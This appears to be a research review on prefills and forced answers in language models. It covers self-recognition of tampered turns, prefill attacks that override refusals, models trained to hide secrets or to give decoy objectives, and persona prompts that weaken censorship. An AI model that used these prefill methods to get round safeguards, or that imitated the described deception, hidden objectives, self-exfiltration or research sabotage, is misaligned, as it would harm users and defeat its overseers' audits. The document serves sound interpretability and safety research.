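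The 95% figure shows what Opus can work out when someone gives it a reason to look, which most truncation and prefill experiments don't do. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in ordinary chats and asked 14 models to continue. For every model, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier write-up by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same research group, also found that models rarely raised the subject themselves.

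A replaced turn may affect a model even if the model doesn't mention it. When asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. However, the original chats came from public datasets, so the model only had to spot a turn that didn't match the others, not recognize its own writing.

Warning a model in advance changes its answers as well as its reports, so disclosing the intervention changes what an experiment measures. When the system prompt mentioned possible prefills, Opus 4.5's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also made it more likely to abandon an unaltered earlier reply, which it did in 12% of cases instead of 1%.

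### Altered reasoning on exam questions

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found much lower detection rates. They tested four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They used real thinking blocks and questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. They altered half of the traces and warned the models that someone might have done so. In early experiments without the warning, results were consistently at chance.

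Even with it, the models were usually only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. The changes were large. In one condition, the researchers deleted the second half of a finished trace, and in another they replaced the whole trace with a different model's reasoning on the same problem. When the second half was deleted, most results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were not significantly better than guessing.

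The test that deletes half the trace is the closest of these to ordinary truncation. Its result is fairly reassuring, because open-weight models don't seem to recognise a shortened trace as tampered with, at least not in a way they can report. But they may still respond to the missing reasoning. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, models often resumed reasoning after a forced stop.

Napa and colleagues also gave each model traces that another model had written, half of them altered. A model that knew its own way of reasoning especially well should have detected changes to its own traces more easily. None of the four models did significantly better on its own traces. The researchers conclude that the models' limited success came from a general ability to spot odd reasoning. But with 200 MMLU-Pro questions, the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points.

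The models also struggled to find a change even after the researchers had told them that there was one and what kind it was. On MMLU-Pro, they located an irrelevant extra step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. In a related test, they had to report an inserted step while still reasoning. Their accuracy fell well below chance when the step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the one before.

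These results conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than they first appear to. The open-weight models Wang and colleagues tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, also almost never detected inserted text when asked the standard question. The high detection rates came mostly from Claude models, which Napa and colleagues couldn't include because their test required prefilling the real reasoning.

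The tasks also differed. Text favouring blockbuster games conflicts with a stable preference for indie games, and the model may notice that conflict or create one by changing its answer. The model has no such preference to compare with a solution to a physics problem, and competent solutions to the same problem tend to look alike. Deleting steps leaves only the model's own words, so there is no unfamiliar style to detect.

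Both studies warned models about tampering, so the warning alone can't explain the gap. Opus did best when it could reason about whether the text was its own. Napa and colleagues instead asked models to judge a finished trace in their final output, or to mention a change while also solving the problem. Models might do better with a separate chance to inspect the trace.

Neither set of results is a good guide to the latest models. The newest models Wang and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several more since. Anthropic no longer accepts prefilled replies on its recent models, so outsiders can test those models mainly with fabricated earlier turns, which Opus 4.5 detected least often.

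### Differences in confidence

A model can respond differently to its own text without reporting that it recognises it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain of the next token:

H = −(the sum over all tokens of p × ln p)

The entropy is about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

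Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model processed all the answers as if it were writing them. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. A version of Llama 3.1 70B without chat training did not show this difference, so the effect seems to come from that training. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

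Inserted text can also conflict with something the model was about to write. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B tended to pick the same food each time. When G. and Lindsey started its reply with "Haggis is", the model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis.

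If foreign text makes a model less certain of its next word, it may also lower the probability of a forced answer, even if the model still chooses the same answer. The experimenter might then mistake the model's unfamiliarity with the text for doubt about the question. G. and Lindsey measured whole replies rather than single answer letters, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

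### Planting an intention

If a model can report that a word inserted into its response was not its own, it must be comparing that word with something. It might use the conversation to estimate what it would probably have written. Or it might use activations from before the insertion, which could contain information about what it was going to write.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in Claude models. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

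Lindsey then repeated the test with a concept planted in the model's earlier activations. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey took the activations from a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 processed the original sentence made the model much more likely to accept "bread" as intentional. It often made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

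Two controls strengthen the result. Planting the concept of a different random word didn't have the same effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. Planting "bread" after the inserted reply, while the model processed the question about it, didn't have the effect either. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its earlier activations.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's earlier state can conflict with the answer an experimenter gives it. But it doesn't show that the model had already chosen a word. Lindsey acknowledges that the model may draw on anything from the original text to a specific plan for its reply. When "bread" is added to the activations for the sentence, the model could also newly infer that "bread" was a plausible response.

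G. and Lindsey ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 70B. After the model had written about haggis from the inserted opening, they replaced its stored activations for the question about any food with those for "Describe haggis". For four of five topics, the probability that the model would report a prefill fell from at least 56% to below 1%. The reverse swap could make it report a prefill when there had been none.

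The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the reply, just before the model gave its verdict, so the model must compare the reply with its stored activations when someone asks about it. G. and Lindsey interpret those activations as containing an intention, but the activations also contain the question. If the question now appears to be about haggis, a reply about haggis fits it whether or not the model intended one. Lindsey's experiment is stronger on this point because it left the sentence in place and checked that the model could still copy it out.

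### Disowned text in safety evaluations

Wang and colleagues also asked models about 500 synthetic transcripts from misalignment-continuation tests, in which an AI agent does something seriously harmful, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer. They cut each transcript in its last quarter, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

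This figure has no control for false alarms. That would require similar transcripts that Opus had written itself, and it is hard to get Opus to behave that badly without a prefill. A model would disown these transcripts if it could recognise its own text, but also if it disowned all bad behaviour, including its own.

Their tests on harmless versions of the same kinds of task suggest that authorship may not be the main reason. When asked a similarly worded question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, meaning it denied writing its own transcripts as often as it denied writing other models'. A more detailed question raised this to 73.2%. The comparison with the harmful transcripts isn't exact, because another model invented those in full and they may contain more signs of being artificial.

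Models also responded to clues unrelated to style or misconduct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming work that had succeeded. Gemini claimed to remember "the whole thinking process" behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all such work, including most of its own successes.

The testing software had also left clues by accident. When the researchers reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, the software added tags that people couldn't see in its transcript viewer but that other models received as text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. On ordinary chats, its attribution rate, apparently the share of transcripts it disowned, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On programming transcripts, removing the tags raised the rate, but by a smaller amount.

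If models recognise that they didn't write these transcripts, evaluators may overestimate how well the models would behave after starting to misbehave on their own. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better behaved, better at spotting prefills or better at spotting evaluations, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

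Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, ran a test that does have a control. They started replies to harmful requests with compliant openings and let ten open-weight models continue. They then asked Lindsey's question, whether the model had meant to say that, and compared the answers with those for replies the models had written without a prefill.

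Where the prefill had changed whether the reply was safe, the models claimed on average to have meant 27.3% of the prefilled replies. They claimed to have meant only 49.3% of their natural replies, so a denial was weak evidence of a prefill. Qwen3-14B did best, with a rate 74.1 percentage points higher for natural replies than for prefilled ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had little or no gap, or claimed prefilled replies more often.

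The gap disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues asked the larger Qwen models whether anyone had tampered with the reply. The models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. These answers don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, since a reply can be an accident without anyone having tampered with it. But a model that had recognised the inserted text should have changed its answer to both questions after a prefill.

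Much of the gap seems to come from the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in each model's activations and removed it. The gap fell to nearly zero in all six models they altered this way. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in some of these models, so refusal may not be the only cause, though doing so left the gap almost unchanged in Gemma 3 27B.

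The researchers also tried harmless openings that had nothing to do with the user's request. The gap almost disappeared for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, compared with 22 and 42 points for harmful openings on the same full set of requests. These two models seem to have been disowning the harmful openings because they were harmful, not because they were inserted. The larger Gemma models had at least as big a gap with harmless openings, so they were responding to something other than harmfulness, perhaps only that the opening didn't fit the request.

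Training improved the models' answers to the question about intention but didn't give them a general ability to recognise prefills. After Nguyen and colleagues trained models to answer that question correctly, the gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. Answers to the question about tampering didn't improve, even in models that had originally shown some ability to answer it.

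## Prefill attacks and models with known hidden knowledge

The compliant openings that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for replies to harmful requests are a form of prefill attack, which gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse. The content is all an attacker needs, but an investigator studying the model needs to know whether the continuation reveals anything about the refusal it replaced.

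### Prefills that override refusals

Prefilling often overrides refusals in open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each, on 50 models from six providers, using 179 clearly harmful requests. For nearly every model, at least one prefill worked on almost every request. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large recent models, but it still gave harmful answers to 75% of the requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

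In these figures, a request counts as a success if any of 115 prefills worked, so the researchers also gave each model 115 attempts without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests in that test. A model that complied only 1.5% of the time on every request would reach about 82% over 115 attempts, so DeepSeek-R1 may still refuse most of the time. But repetition doesn't explain most of the effect of prefilling. With only the best kind of prefill and five attempts, five of the six large models that Struppek and colleagues highlight still gave harmful answers to between 74% and more than 90% of the requests.

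### Why the first few words matter

The usual explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. It measured how much each pair's next-token probabilities differed at each position in the same harmful answers. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how the models started a reply.

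Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. People who write training examples rarely write a reply that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers prefilled the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

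They also ran the reverse experiment, starting the replies of the base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. With the refusal, these rates fell to 2.1% to 16.4% for Llama and 1.0% to 14.1% for Gemma, depending on which of five openings they used.

When a chat model continues a harmful opening or a base model continues a safe one, it is much more plausibly writing text that fits the opening than revealing a motive. If the harmful continuation showed that the chat model secretly wanted to comply, the safe continuation would show that the base model, which has had no chat training, secretly wanted to refuse.

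The 2024 models were small and are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this. Struppek and colleagues found some progress, as GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejected harmful requests when the prefill was in its reasoning. Qi and colleagues also made models more resistant to prefills by training them on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Developers therefore seem able to train this resistance, and a model may lack it only because its developer didn't train for it.

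### What a continuation shows about a refusal

A model's overall chance of giving a harmful reply depends on how likely it is to start in each possible way, and on what it does after each start:

P(harmful reply) = the sum over all openings o of P(o) × P(harmful reply | o)

A prefill sets the probability of one opening to 1. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting with a particular compliant sentence, and a 90% chance of continuing harmfully if it does. Without the prefill, that opening leads to a harmful reply 0.09% of the time. An experimenter who prefills it will measure a harmful reply rate of 90%.

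Both numbers are true of the model. The 90% matters to a developer deciding whether to release the weights, because anyone who downloads them can write the opening. Someone who wants to know what the model tends to do needs to add the 0.09% to the chances from every other opening.

A successful prefill attack shows that the model can produce the content and that its training doesn't reliably stop it once the reply has started. It doesn't show that the model wanted to comply or that its usual refusal was insincere, since a sincere refusal can also be fragile. To call the refusal insincere, we would need evidence that the model complies when it chooses its own words, such as when it thinks nobody is watching.

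When Struppek and colleagues placed a prefill at the start of the thinking block, several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote harmful content in their reasoning and then often refused in the visible reply. The researchers counted these runs as successful attacks, which is reasonable because the harmful content was already readable. But the runs are poor evidence of what the model was willing to do. If Qi and colleagues are right, safety training has its greatest effect at the start of the visible reply, which is where the models refused.

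*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some evidence that a model can represent a text as harmful while continuing it. The study inserted the markers that normally open an assistant turn at various depths in a reply and examined the activations there. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly those activations separated harmful text from harmless text. This fits with models often saying afterwards that they hadn't meant a harmful prefilled reply. However, the separation was far clearer at the inserted markers than at the last word the model had written, so the markers may have prompted the assessment, a doubt that also applies to forced answers.

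### Models trained to keep a secret

With refusals, nobody knows independently what the model "really" wants. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a secret themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny it or keep it hidden when asked:

- The secret-word models, based on Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it. The word itself didn't appear in their training data.
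- The encoded-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of characters, but wouldn't reveal what they said.
- The gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answered questions as if the user were a woman (in one version) or a man (in the other), but denied knowing the user's gender.

Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models had learned them. They asked the secret-word models to think of any word and hint at it, to see whether the hints pointed to the trained word. They tested the second family on new encoded instructions, and the gender models on 400 questions with two possible answers, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. All three families did much better than the original models, and about as well as the original models given the secret in the prompt.

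Cywiński and colleagues then had a smaller language model act as an auditor. It had to guess the secret from a question that asked for it directly, the tested model's reply, and the output of one extraction method. Some methods read the tested model's activations, for example with the logit lens or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features people can label. Others prefilled the start of the tested model's reply, or started the user's next message and had the model finish it as if it were the user.

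| Extra information for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Best method of reading activations | 4.1% | 52.2% | 87.0% |
| Prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Prefilled user message | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

The figures for the encoded instruction are similarity scores for the best of five guesses, and guessing at random would give 50% for gender.

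Prefilling clearly did better than reading activations on two of the three families. But the activations came from a model that often refused, and Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret. With ordinary requests for a hint, reading activations raised the auditor's success rate on the secret word from 42.1% to as much as 85.1%.

The gender models had stored the user's gender in their parameters before anyone prefilled a reply, so the prefill didn't create that information. But it may well have caused the models to retrieve it. If so, the prefill revealed something the models knew in general, and also put them in a state they would not have been in while refusing.

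The encoded instruction is a weaker example of hidden knowledge because the string was in the prompt and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. A high score shows that the model could decode text in its prompt once the prefill had committed it to doing so.

The researchers averaged the gender result over two models with opposite secrets, so a prefill that made both models write "female" every time would have averaged 50%. The actual average was 95.5%, so each model must have been right at least 90% of the time. The answer therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on the prefill.

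### How much the wording mattered

Cywiński and colleagues tried ten wordings for each family on a separate set of questions and kept the best. For the encoded instruction, every wording scored 98% or 100%. For gender, the scores ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and half of the wordings scored within six points of chance. "The gender I've concluded for you is:" scored highest, while "Your gender, according to my data, is:" scored exactly 50%.

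The researchers could choose the best wording because they knew the right answer. An auditor who didn't know it would get different answers from different wordings and have no obvious way to tell which to believe. The 95.5% is a fair estimate of what a well-chosen prefill can do, but an auditor who had to choose a wording without knowing which worked best should expect less, since the ten wordings averaged only 59%.

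Cywiński and colleagues describe the secret-word models as sensitive to the wording too, but all ten wordings scored 0% on them. In a follow-up test on the model whose word was "gold", the prefilled model seldom refused, but it often named a wrong word, such as "secret", and seldom gave the right one. When the researchers also asked for the word in another language, the success rate rose sharply. They think training had suppressed the English word, so the prefill could make the model name a word but not the right one.

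This is one of the clearest cases of a prefill producing an answer that was not there before. The model's hints showed knowledge of its word, but when the prefill required a word, the model gave "secret", which was wrong but fitted the sentence.

### Secrets with a cover story

A model may also have a false answer ready. Li, Phuong and Tan (*Spilling the Beans*, 2025) gave models a hidden objective in the system prompt and told them to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though its flights were much more expensive. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations.

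Without a prefill, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details, depending on the task. When the researchers started its reply with an admission that it had a secret objective, it disclosed all of them on all four tasks. They then added an innocent decoy objective that the model could mention if it revealed that it had a second aim. With the decoy, the share of true details recovered fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks, and Claude mentioned the decoy in at least 94% of interrogations. It often invented details about the decoy before answering honestly at the end.

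Li and colleagues had put both the true objective and the decoy in Claude's prompt. Claude had to name an objective to continue the prefill, and it could name the decoy without breaking its instructions. A prefilled confession can therefore be false even when the model has access to the truth and has just admitted to hiding something.

Anyone who trains a model can also train it to withstand prefills. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. Some of the training examples begin with prefilled text and continue without revealing the behaviour. If a prefill fails to extract a secret, the model may have no secret, or it may have been trained this way.

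### Censored models

Secrets that researchers add through brief training may be easier or harder to extract than ones that arise in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural example, open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false claims about them, but sometimes answer accurately.

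The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They took the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, tuned their methods on 10 and tested them on the other 90. To establish the correct answers, they collected facts from the replies of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and kept the more than 1,500 that came up repeatedly and that another model judged to be true.

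The prefills added no information about the answer. For most of the tests, the researchers turned the question into the start of a statement. For example, "How have human rights groups described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees?" became "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". Any names, dates or events that followed had to come from the model. Some questions hint at the answer, such as one that asks how policies have affected Uyghur traditions, which implies that they have. But the models saw the same questions without a prefill, so those hints can't account for the improvement.

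An AI judge gave each reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 and checked the reply against the list of facts. The transcript method in the table is a prefill without the usual chat markers.

| Model and method | Honesty score | Facts mentioned | Replies with a falsehood | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no prefill | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prefilled reply | 53.4 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 2.2% |
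| Qwen3-32B, prefilled user message | 37.9 | 46.6% | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, transcript | 62.9 | 53.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, no prefill | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, prefilled reply | 23.1 | 21.5% | 48.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, prefilled user message | 15.5 | 8.6% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, transcript | 34.8 | 29.2% | 29.4% | 5.1% |

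Prefilling the reply made both models more honest overall. For the smaller model, it slightly increased the share of replies that contained a falsehood, from 45.4% to 48.3%. This difference is within the error bars, and the fall in refusals can account for it. Among replies that weren't refusals, the share with a falsehood barely changed, going from about 55% to 53%.

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that these models rarely produce falsehoods when prefilled. That seems too generous, because 29% of one model's prefilled replies and 48% of the other's contained at least one falsehood. Someone who took a single prefilled reply as what the model believed would often be misled.

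Prefilling the user's message was the best method on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' model families, but here it lowered both models' honesty scores. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, so it made few false claims and mentioned few facts. Qwen3-32B finished the user's message and then wrote another assistant reply, which was still almost always censored. A method that works very well on secrets planted by researchers may therefore reduce honesty in models that developers trained to censor.

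### Answering as an "unbiased AI"

The transcript method was the most successful prefill. The researchers made up a document about a conversation in which a censored Chinese AI avoids the question. According to an analysis in the document, a more objective AI would have answered differently. The text stops just after the label "Unbiased AI:", and the model continues from there.

The method worked even better on some much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 82.6, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 75.6. Casademunt and colleagues think the label leads the model to take on an unbiased persona. The models often still wrote false claims, but presented them as what a censored model would say.

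On this interpretation, the prefill changes which character the model is writing. The assistant character gives the official account and the unbiased character gives a different one, so neither is automatically the model's own view. If the label had been "Flat-Earth AI:", the model could presumably have written a good case for a flat Earth, but we wouldn't take that as evidence that it believes the Earth is flat. We can treat the unbiased character's answers as informative only because the researchers already had a list of facts to check them against.

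In this set-up, the model is also told that the official reply was wrong. A model that knew nothing about a subject could do fairly well by contradicting the official position, because the researchers chose questions on which that position is mostly false. But contradiction alone wouldn't produce the right dates and names, so the long list of specific facts is good evidence of knowledge.

The censorship can also weaken without a new character. When the researchers filled the earlier conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, Qwen3-32B's honesty score rose to 66.1, slightly higher than with the transcript. Most of this improvement seems to have come from having any earlier conversation, since ordinary chat replies helped too. The censorship training may have applied mainly to single questions at the start of a chat, in which case almost any unusual context would weaken it,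 including a switch to an "unbiased" character.

### Knowing, believing and being willing to say

These experiments are easier to interpret if we separate three things that people often call belief. A model knows something if it has information that it can use or write down under some conditions. A standing belief must also hold across contexts. Willingness to say something is the chance that the model says it when nobody has written part of its reply.

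Prefilling is best at showing what a model knows. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't have written hundreds of correct facts about censored events without having learned them, whichever character it was writing. A failed prefill is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know something. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten replies per question, prefilling the smaller Qwen model's replies recovered 36.7% of the facts. Training the same model on honest answers about unrelated subjects recovered 73.2%. That training couldn't have taught it the facts, so prefilling missed at least about half of what the model knew.

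A prefill can also impair a model's abilities. When GPT-OSS-120B had to continue from a prefilled reply without reasoning first, most of Struppek and colleagues' prefills lowered its accuracy on competition maths by 10 to 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2%.

The best evidence about standing beliefs in these studies comes from a different test, in which Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own earlier replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether the replies were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful replies as inaccurate, and 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. The model could therefore state a false claim as the assistant and still mark it as false when told another model had written it.

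This supports the view that the model represents the accurate account as true and has a trained habit of giving a different one. But the model may instead have learned two accounts and which kind of speaker gives each. Asked directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, Qwen3-32B fell to 75.3% balanced accuracy, and the smaller model fell from 83.2% to 34.4%, well below chance. The smaller model reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. Its answers depended heavily on whether it was speaking about itself, whatever it believed.

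Prefills are worst at measuring willingness, because they remove the model's choice of how to begin. Ordinary replies measure it directly. Qwen3-32B answered some sensitive questions accurately without a prefill, so it was sometimes willing. The gender models used the user's gender in ordinary advice but almost always denied knowing it when asked. That denial is still part of how they behave, even if a prefill gets them to reveal the gender.

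### What models without a secret would say

None of these experiments reports a negative control, in which researchers prefill a model that has no secret and count how often it invents one. Without that control, the results show how well prefilling recovers a secret that exists, but not how well it detects whether a model has one.

Cywiński and colleagues used the original models, which had no secret, to check their methods of reading activations. Words drawn from those models' activations did not help the auditor guess the gender, and made it worse at guessing the secret word. But they report no prefills on the original models. A prefill that ends with "The gender I've concluded for you is:" can hardly be continued with anything except a gender, so the original Gemma model might have named one too.

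Li and colleagues ran every task both with and without a hidden objective. They used the runs without one to count false confessions to a direct question, but they report prefill results only for models that had an objective. Casademunt and colleagues don't report a similar control for the censored models, which would use questions about events that never happened, or on which the official account is right, and count how often the "unbiased AI" invented a cover-up.

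In all three studies, the investigators also knew what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that the model was hiding a word, an instruction or the user's gender. In a real audit, investigators may not know at the start whether the model is hiding anything. The "gold" model and Claude had real secrets and still gave false ones when prefilled. "Secret" is a poor candidate for a secret word, but Claude's decoy would be much harder to dismiss because it came with invented supporting details.

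## Tests for telling a revealed answer from a manufactured one

Researchers who train a model to keep a secret can check a prefilled confession against what they taught it, but there is no such reference for an answer forced partway through an ordinary trace. A forced answer is revealed if the state the researcher wants to measure already existed when the trace was cut and determined the answer. It is manufactured if the inserted text produced the answer. Many answers will be a mixture, because a model may have worked out most of an answer before the cut and finish only when forced to respond.

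### Validity without an answer key

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to check whether a test measures a quality, such as anxiety, that no single observation can establish. The researcher works out what else should be true if the test measures that quality, then checks whether it is.

In their example, students who score high on an anxiety test also have sweatier palms after being told they failed an exam. That would also happen if the test measured academic ambition. But ambition should be related to social class and career aims, so if the scores are unrelated to both, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. A forced answer has rival explanations too. The model may tend to pick one letter, copy the last number in the trace, or do a quick calculation only because it was made to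 answer.

Cronbach and Meehl also point out that people who define a quality differently need different evidence for it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same results can convince one but not the other. So researchers who force a model to answer must first decide whether they are measuring its final answer, its working answer or a standing belief.

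Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every score reflects both the quality being measured and the method used to measure it. In one dataset they re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings seem to have depended more on who was doing the rating than on courtesy itself, though the word-association scores were unreliable, which would lower the second correlation.

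Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. If the prefills "The best answer is (" and "My answer is (" both produce B, that is evidence of reliability. Agreement between a forced answer and a hundred free continuations is better evidence that B was the model's likely final answer.

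Language-model research often omits such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers coded twice. The paper's recommendations include measuring the effect of any required answer format, which applies directly to forced answers.

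These seven tests adapt the same ideas to forced answers and prefills:

| Test | Points to a revealed answer | Points to a manufactured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the demand | The answer and its probability stay about the same | They change with the wording, format or order of the options |
| Resample from the cut | Free continuations end in each answer about as often as the forced probabilities suggest | The two differ by more than sampling error |
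| Use an independently trained probe | The probe finds the same answer before the demand, even when that answer is wrong | A probe that works well elsewhere favours a different answer or none |
| Run a negative control | With nothing to find, the model rarely gives a confident answer | The model gives confident answers anyway |
| Plant a known answer | The forced answer matches the planted one and changes when it does | The forced answer misses it |
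| Predict later behaviour | Without the demand, the model goes on to act on the answer | The model acts on a different answer |
| Check the response to the demand | The model answers at once and treats the text normally | The model reasons further first, or treats the text as someone else's |

Cronbach and Meehl describe general versions of most of these tests, such as changing a test's instructions, comparing groups that ought to differ and watching how people arrive at their answers. Using both resampling and probes follows Campbell and Fiske's advice to compare dissimilar methods. The versions in the table, including which results count as evidence of a revealed or a manufactured answer, are new proposals.

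### Changing the demand

To test stability, the researcher keeps the trace up to the cut and changes only what follows. The changes should include different stems, formats and option orders. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of telling people to answer truthfully, then to impress an employer. If a temporary influence like this changes scores greatly, the scores are weak evidence of how people typically behave.

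Many studies don't vary the wording they use to demand an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer after every step of a trace, with one fixed opening for each task. *Reasoning Theater* used one wording for each of its two main models, and the wordings differed, so a difference between the models' results could come from the wording.

The pattern of results can stay the same even when a change to the prompt alters every number. *MuSeToM* (2026) tested whether four recent models could predict when a character in a story would revise a belief. With the original wording, adding an "uncertain" option lowered the share of predicted changes from 76.7% to 59.2% for cues that should change the belief, and from 41.7% to 35.0% for misleading cues that shouldn't. With neutral wording and the extra option, the models still predicted changes 19.2 percentage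 points more often after misleading cues than after obviously irrelevant ones (95% interval 9.2 to 29.2). Similarly, the forced probability of answer B might fall from 90% to 70% under a different stem while B remains the favourite. The researcher could then report that B is ahead, but shouldn't report the 90% as the model's confidence.

An "undecided" option is especially useful partway through a trace, when the model may not have finished working out its answer. Getting the same answer to different versions of the demand is still weak evidence by itself that the model had already settled on it, because every version makes the model commit early and all of them could trigger the same quick calculation.

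### Comparing the answer with continuations and a probe

Resampling tests whether the forced-answer distribution Fₖ matches the natural answer distribution Nₖ at the same truncation point. If they differ, the model may still have had a working answer at that point.

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues recommend resampling because a single continuation can't show which result a model tends to give. For one of their tasks, they ran 50 continuations from each point and kept the point only if at least 45 gave the same result. This produces clean labels but removes the points where results are mixed. A forced answer is most likely to mislead at those points, so a study of forcing should keep them and report the full distribution of results.

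The probe's labels must not come from forced answers, because the probe would then not be an independent check. Scalena and colleagues took their labels from forced answers. One of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks also does this, by inserting "So, the answer is:" after each sentence. The researcher should also train a second probe to predict which option the model will mention next, as Han and colleagues did.

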